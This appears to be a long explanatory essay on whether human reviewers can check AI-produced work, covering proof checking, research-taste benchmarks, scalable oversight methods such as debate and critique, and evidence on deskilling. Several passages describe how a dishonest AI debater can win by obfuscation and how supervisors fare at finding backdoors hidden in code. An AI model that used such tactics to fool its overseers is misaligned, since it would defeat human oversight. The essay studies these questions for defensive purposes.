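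The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to review in this respect, because its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The company Axiom has released a checked proof, but according to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The post treats the existence of a proof as the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. That is reasonable, because random mistakes in a definition would probably make the theorem false, and then the proof would fail.

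Someone who wants to learn from the written argument has more to check. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. A step in the written proof can be wrong even when the theorem is true and the formal proof is valid. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in the worst case, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The worst case is little evidence about the typical paper, but the examples show that the mismatch occurs in practice.

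In mathematics, therefore, reviewing a proof takes much less skill than writing one. Reviewers have to know what the question means, and most specialists do, including those who could never have answered it. As long as somebody does the reading, the impossible-task argument fails here.

### Judging which research is worth doing

A reviewer can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they are factors of 8051, but has no similar way to check a research proposal. It may take years to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing, and ideas that nobody pursues are never tested. So people who want to know whether an AI can judge proposals usually compare its judgments with those of experts.

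In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers.

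A score of 60 percent on 92 pairs is only weak evidence that the model could predict the researchers' preferences at all. Someone tossing a coin would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 19 runs out of 20.

The human figure is more interesting. Suppose that each pair has a correct answer, that a researcher and the test's labels are each right with probability a, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

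a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

which gives a value for a of about 0.87. On these assumptions, the labels are wrong for about one pair in eight, and a perfect judge would score only 87 percent. The test would count that judge's better decisions as mistakes.

Even 87 percent may overstate how good the experts' judgment is. If researchers share the same fashions and blind spots, they will often agree when they are wrong, and a model could raise its score by learning their prejudices. Baig and colleagues also kept only the labels in which researchers reported strong confidence, because they wanted cases on which people agree, so agreement on an ordinary pair of proposals is probably lower. Expert labels of this kind can show that a model has unusual preferences, but not whether those preferences are better or worse than the experts'.

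Later research can also serve as a standard. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals using only papers published up to the end of 2025, then compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The agents often found the right topics but fell short on concrete approaches. Because an idea that appeared in no human paper might have been an opportunity researchers missed, experts also rated proposals without knowing where they came from. They gave the lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared. Those ideas may have been weak, but experts trained in a field may also undervalue what the field has overlooked.

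Expert opinion matters less when we can judge a choice by its results. *TasteVal* (2026) measures the experimental research taste of AI systems against that of human experts. Choosing a good experiment is a narrower skill than judging a whole proposal, and the experiment's outcome can help show who chose well. A model might choose better than the experts, and a test based on agreement with experts could not detect that.

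In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train faults such as deception out of small models, and scored the results on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. A reviewer can judge such a method without being able to invent it, because its score on a benchmark that the agent never trained on is evidence that it works, though someone still has to decide whether a benchmark for deception measures deception. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly for safety, citing an argument that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement would let their errors pass.

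### Extending the reviewer's reach

When people can't check a piece of work unaided, an AI may be able to turn the check into one they can do. In the route example, a reviewer can't confirm that no shorter route exists among 1,814,400, but a critic who disagrees only has to produce one shorter route, which the reviewer can check by adding up the distances. Similarly, a critic can refute the claim "this change has no security holes" by producing an input that breaks in. Recognising a flaw often doesn't take great skill, even when finding it does.

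In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues reported that people who saw an AI's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. But if the critic finds no flaws, that is only weak evidence that the work is sound, because the critic may have missed them, as all 11 systems did with seven of Litvak's planted omissions.

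In a debate, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides who has won. In the most ambitious form, the two sides narrow their disagreement as they go. If an argument has 1,024 steps and the attacker says in each round which half of the remaining steps contains the mistake, ten rounds leave a single step for the judge to assess. This suits a reviewer who could not have written the argument but can follow any one step of it.

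In the best-known experiment, from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered questions about a story they had not read, while two AI debaters who had read it argued for different answers. The judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. This is a large gain, but the judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had been allowed to read the story. They were in the position of a reviewer who has not followed a project, not of a mathematician facing a proof that no person could have found.

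Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested that difference in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, where the debaters' only advantage was greater ability, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. So the evidence for debate is stronger when the reviewer lacks information than when the reviewer lacks ability.

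In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues found a similar pattern in games where one AI model supervised another of different strength. They estimated how often supervision would succeed when the supervised model was rated 400 points above its supervisor on the Elo scale used in chess. The estimate was 52 percent for debate and 10 percent for finding a backdoor hidden in code, which is closer to what many reviewers do. The games did not test human supervisors.

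A dishonest debater can also win by being confusing. It can make a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find, so the honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents rules under which the honest side can win with about as much computing effort as its opponent. The proof assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is. The result is mathematical and doesn't cover how human judges behave.

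The third method is to split the work into parts that a person can check. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries. People could judge each step without reading the book. This works well when every part can be right or wrong on its own. It would have helped less with the contract, because a reviewer who sees one clause at a time may approve a summary of each and never ask what the whole contract leaves out.

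Leike said in his talk that such proposals were still only ideas, and that building prototypes was the way to find out how well they worked. The prototypes have shown that assistance can help reviewers a great deal, though mostly with questions they could have answered with more time or more to read. The false-trust study from 2026 found that plain explanations, a one-sided form of help, can even raise the share of wrong answers that people accept.

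### A skill that practice cannot restore

Engineers whose skills are rusty are usually advised to write some code by hand every week, but practice can't restore a skill that nobody ever had. Premise 3 of the readiness argument, about lost practice, doesn't apply to Claude's proof, since Claude took no practice away from anyone by finding it. Yet the worry about readiness remains, because a reviewer who can't judge such work is just as unready as one who has forgotten how.

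Bainbridge faced a similar problem with unforeseen faults, and wanted operators to practise general strategies for handling them. A mathematician who proves theorems by hand every Friday is unlikely to overtake Claude, but may stay good at reading definitions and noticing when a statement is too weak. This practice has a different purpose, which is to preserve the ability to check, and it can work only where checking is easier than producing.

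Where checking the work is no easier than doing it, the work itself has to be made easier to check. Bainbridge wanted plant computers to work in a way that people could follow, and a reviewer can ask the same of an AI. Anthropic's researchers did something like this when they worked with Claude on how to present its proof, although the Lean version had already checked the logic. A firm can ask an AI for simpler code, a formal proof or a test that would expose a mistake, and refuse work that comes with none of these.

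Reviewers can also settle for a weaker claim. A delivery manager rarely needs to know that a proposed route is the shortest possible, only that it is shorter than the one the vans drive now, which the manager can check by adding up the distances on each route. The manager may still miss a shorter route, but won't approve one that is longer than the current route.

For a research proposal, it is harder to find a weaker claim that is still useful, because experts disagree about the main question, which is whether the idea is good enough to fund. Nobody can check their judgement of the proposal, but a funder can pay for a small trial first and make a judgement about the results that somebody can check. However, the trial takes months, and an idea that needs ten years to succeed may look like a failure after one.

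## Whether reviewing keeps the reviewer's skill alive

Premise 3 of the readiness argument, that people who hand work to a machine stop practising it, is based on operators who mostly watched instruments. Reviewers read the work, and sometimes also test it and find and correct faults. If this counts as practice, a firm whose staff review AI-written work all day may have little reason to worry that they will lose their skills.

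Whether reviewing keeps a reviewer's skill alive probably depends on what the reviewer does and which skill we mean. Bainbridge wrote that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". A reviewer who reads a draft and finds it convincing is in a similar position, because the AI has done the working out. But a reviewer who spends an hour finding out why a program gives the wrong total has done plenty of thinking.

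### Detecting, diagnosing and producing

Suppose an AI writes a cost forecast that adds sales tax twice. Noticing that the total looks too high is detection, working out that the tax appears twice is diagnosis, and building a correct forecast is production. Different kinds of review should exercise these skills to different degrees:

| What the reviewer does | Detecting | Diagnosing | Producing |
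|---|---|---|---|
| Approves after a glance | Hardly | No | No |
| Reads closely and finds nothing wrong | Some | Little | No |
| Returns the draft and explains the fault | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Corrects the fault | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Makes a rough forecast before reading the AI's | Yes | If the two differ | Yes |

These entries are only expectations based on what each activity involves. If they are roughly right, even a conscientious reviewer gets less practice as AI improves, because there are fewer faults to explain and correct.

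An accountant who built forecasts for twenty years may lose some of that skill, while a trainee who has only ever reviewed AI forecasts may never learn to build one. Mitchell and colleagues worry about both, and warn that users may never develop the foundations for expertise. A study has to test experienced people before and after a change to show that they lost skill, but it has to compare ways of learning to show that novices fail to learn.

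### What pilots kept and what they lost

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency, stopped flying for four months and were then tested again. Their hand–eye skills held up surprisingly well, but they became significantly worse at thinking tasks such as recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

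Airline pilots are a closer match to reviewers, since they remain on duty while the automation flies the plane. Casner and colleagues tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator. All had practised flying and navigating by hand in their early training, but only two said they ever switched off all the main flying aids to keep in practice, and none still practised navigating by radio beacon.

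The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact. They had more trouble navigating without the flight computer and recognising instrument failures after the experimenters had secretly disabled the warnings. When navigating by beacon, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, and the average error in those five was nearly 4,700 feet.

Airline procedures already require something like review. When the computer works out where to begin the descent, the crew should make their own rough calculation, and when it takes a new course, they should check a chart. This duty did not keep the pilots' navigation skills sharp, but how they carried it out may have mattered, since pilots whose thoughts strayed more while the automation was on did worse at the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they stay actively engaged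 in supervising the automation. That is hard to do. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot and 7 percent of the time when flying by hand without aids.

This is the best evidence from aviation that attentive checking works as practice, but it is a correlation among 16 people. Pilots whose minds wander may navigate badly for other reasons. The researchers tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so they could only infer that skills had declined.

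Manual skills fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach and found that performance differed with their level of practice and training. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recent practice predicted these pilots' performance better than total flying experience. A reviewer's years of experience may likewise be poor evidence of their current skill.

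### Doctors who alternated between AI and no AI

The most cited evidence of skill loss from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

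The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so the decline can't be due to their never having learned the skill.

The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences between the patients, or the time of year, could still have contributed. Some other measures also fit poorly with a general loss of skill. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and when they found any adenomas, they found the same number on average. Margondai and colleagues list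 these and other published objections, including that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking.

Three months is also a short time for a skill built over decades to fade. The doctors may instead have changed a habit, such as searching less actively because on many days a box would appear around anything suspicious.

A later Norwegian trial fits that explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. The outcome was the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

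| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group showed a significant change from before to after. The rise among inexperienced doctors almost vanished when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that the loss may be temporary.

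The trial has weaknesses of its own. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Unlike someone reviewing a contract, a doctor performing a colonoscopy works live and can't reread. But the Polish doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves, so if the decline was real, continuing the work did not protect their ability to find abnormalities once a machine had started finding some of them. The closest parallel is a reviewer who reads every page but lets an AI reviewer flag the problems. Even if the loss is a temporary habit, that reviewer could still miss problems on the first day the AI reviewer is unavailable.

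### Learning a programming library with AI

The clearest evidence on people who have yet to learn a skill comes from an experiment at Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 Python programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

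The quiz is well suited to the question of review because it tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code. Anthropic gives the average scores as 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, a gap of 17 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster.

The gap was largest for debugging and smallest for reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the fact that both groups read code during the tasks, but people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. If so, people learned what they practised, and reading working code did not teach them to diagnose faulty code. The breakdown by skill was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

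From screen recordings, the researchers identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
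| Asked a little at first, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Weighted by group size, the top three patterns average about 69 percent, roughly the same as the people who had no AI, and the bottom three average about 33 percent.

Like good reviewers, the two people in the top row took code they had not written and questioned it until they understood it. At first they looked almost the same as the four who had the AI write everything. They differed in what they did after the code appeared. But two people are too few to establish much, and participants chose how to use the AI. Someone who likes to understand things may ask more questions and also do better on a quiz, however they work.

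People who asked the AI to find and fix the faults scored worst. They left diagnosis to the AI, and diagnosis is the skill a reviewer most needs when work is bad. The assistant was an old model in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people who use agents to end up knowing even less, because they don't have to think about what to ask.

Other results suggest that the form of the help matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI improved pupils' practice work but lowered their later unaided scores, while a tutor designed to support learning largely avoided the harm. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it, but the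 study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Immediate feedback may explain the benefit, since the system points out a missed growth while the trainee can still see it. However, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had the same kind of help and kept no clear benefit.

Research on older tools gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skills. They add that pupils using calculators still had to do the reasoning themselves, while generative AI can do that for them too.

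### The missing study

None of this research measures how reviewing alone affects skill. Casner's pilots both supervised and flew, the Polish doctors examined patients throughout, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers spent less than an hour learning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

Longer-running studies from 2026 have gaps too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* discusses a four-week study of dialogues with AI that recorded a decline but had no group working without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a shift in how newer cohorts practise, but its tests do not establish that AI caused it. The study of 400 code reviewers described earlier tracked what they approved as they gained experience, but did not test what they could find. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026),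 a review of the wider research, warns that "assisted performance is not retained competence", so good results from reviewers who have AI help can't show whether they have kept their own skill.

To isolate the effect of reviewing, researchers would assign some experienced people to review AI-written work and others to produce the same kind of work themselves. After six months or a year, they would test how well both groups could detect defects, diagnose them and produce the work without AI. Nobody seems to have published such a study. *Looks Fine to Me* offers a hint. It found that people with more programming experience caught more silent defects, but found no such link for experience with AI agents. However, it compared different people at one point in time and did not track changes in anyone's skill.

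Until such a study exists, it is safest to assume that people keep the skills they use. Reviewers who diagnose faults every day probably stay good at it, while those who mostly approve sound work probably get little practice at anything except reading.

### How a better check can leave weaker reviewers

Even if reviewers' skills fade, an organisation could pay to maintain them. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, model how much an organisation would choose to pay when an automated check does part of the reviewing.

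In the model, evidence about whether an item is faulty comes from three sources, which add up:

evidence = baseline + human skill + automated check

The baseline is what people without special training would notice. More evidence makes faulty items easier to tell from sound ones. If reviewers wrongly flag 5 percent of sound items, then

share of errors detected = Φ(√evidence − 1.645)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. These are the results for organisations with a weaker and a stronger check, after the check has worked without interruption for a long time:

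| | Weaker check | Stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Human skill | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Automated check | 2.25 | 16 |
| Errors detected while the check works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

When the check fails, it no longer adds to the total evidence. The organisation with the stronger check falls from 16.73 units of evidence to 0.73, because it has kept almost no human skill.

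It let the skill lapse because skill added so little while the check worked. With no check, raising reviewers' skill from 2 units to 3 would raise detection by 12 percentage points. With the weaker check, detection would rise from 68.3 to 75.8 percent. With the stronger check, it would rise from 99.57 to 99.70 percent, or about one more error caught in every 800.

Skill costs money to maintain because 15 percent of it fades each period and doing work by hand is slower than letting the AI do it. The organisation weighs that cost against the errors that skill would prevent, now and in future failures. It keeps all of its routine practice with the weaker check but none with the stronger one, when it pays only for a little training.

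The model assumes no complacency, and its managers foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from missed errors. Over the long run, the organisation with the stronger check misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weaker check. But during failures the organisation with the stronger check misses more, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. Managers who bear only part of the harm keep less skill. With a check of medium strength, detection at the first failure falls from 50 percent when they bear all the harm to 23 percent when they bear 30 percent of it.

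### Which assumptions produce the 21.5 percent

Gan and Gan chose the numbers in their illustration rather than estimating them from data. The general result, that a better check reduces what the organisation invests in skill, holds under fairly broad conditions, but the size of the drop depends on the chosen costs, how fast skill fades, and how often the check fails. The 21.5 percent figure is also a worst case, reached after a long spell without failures. The average at the start of a failure is about 28 percent.

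The assumption that matters most for reviewers is that skill comes only from doing the work by hand or from training, so reviewing with the check switched on adds none. If attentive review maintained even some skill, the fall would be smaller. The missing study would show whether it does.

The model also assumes that reviewers and the check contribute separate evidence, so one can replace the other. The result can fail when a check makes expertise more valuable, for example if only an expert can tell which of the check's warnings matter.

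The illustration also leaves out some of a reviewer's advantages. It fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, but a reviewer who can easily return work could flag more of it while the check is failing. Allowing a rate of 20 percent raises detection at the first failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. A reviewer may also be able to wait until the check is working again. Both responses depend on knowing that the check has failed. If it stops catching one kind of error and nobody notices, reviewers will keep working as before, with almost no skill of their own to make up for it.

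Skill recovers once people start rebuilding it. After ten periods without the check, the organisation that lost its skill detects 71.5 percent of errors, only about 6 points less than the other organisation. But training that starts after the check fails comes too late for the first decisions. Suppose reviewers need 1 unit of skill, lose 10 percent each month, and new training takes four months to help. They need about 1.37 units (1 ÷ 0.9³) on the day the check fails.

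### Practice rules for operators

Some regulators make this choice for the organisation by requiring regular practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes the American rules for reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must do 40 hours under supervision before they resume. They also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

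A minimum amount of practice helps only if it covers the skill that fades. Landings mainly exercise aircraft control, the skill Casner's pilots retained best, and involve little diagnosis of unusual faults. Seven quiet shifts keep an operator familiar with the plant but give little experience of emergencies, which is presumably why the reactor rules also require tests and simulated events.

Someone also has to measure how much practice people get. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

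According to Inside Science, Casner's team recommended extra practice in flight or on simulators, and also suggested teaching pilots to monitor the automation actively. Teaching active checking may suit reviewers better than making them do a share of the work by hand, because they can practice it during the hours they already spend reviewing.

### An equivalent for reviewers

Reviewers could meet a quota of 50 reviews a month by only glancing at the work. A better rule would require them to do some reviews without the automated check, on work whose errors the organisers already know. Reviewers should hear the same day which errors they missed and which sound passages they wrongly flagged. Their scores should count the wrong flags too, because otherwise someone who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

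Such drills are much cheaper for reviewers than for operators. Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that learning fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Reviewers don't need fast reactions, and an old contract with a known error is as realistic as a new one. However, reviewers still have to read current work to keep up with a current project.

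Suppose each of a team's eight reviewers spends five hours a quarter on ten old documents, five of which contain one error each. That gives 40 errors a quarter. If the team finds half of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 35 to 65 percent. After a year and 160 errors, the range narrows to roughly 42 to 58 percent. The drills can therefore reveal a large decline across the team, but five errors a quarter are far too few to judge one person. A team that wants to identify individuals who need supervised practice, as the reactor rules do, needs much longer tests.

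People who know that half the documents are faulty will also search harder than usual. The drill measures what they can find when they are alert, and a team can pass it and still miss rare errors in daily work. Planting errors in live work would measure how many of those they catch, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system. A planted error could also reach a client. Old documents avoid both problems, so they are safer for regular practice, with a few planted errors in live work as an occasional test.

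Drills help reviewers stay good at detecting faults and, if they have to explain each fault, at diagnosing them. Drills do little to maintain the skill of producing the work, so a team that may have to redo rejected work itself also needs to produce some work without AI.

The drills will look least necessary where the automated check is best. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation with the weaker or the medium check already keeps enough skill to detect half of all errors when the check fails, so requiring that level of skill adds nothing to its costs. The same requirement adds about 15 percent to the costs of an organisation with the strongest check, which will hardly use the skill until the check fails.
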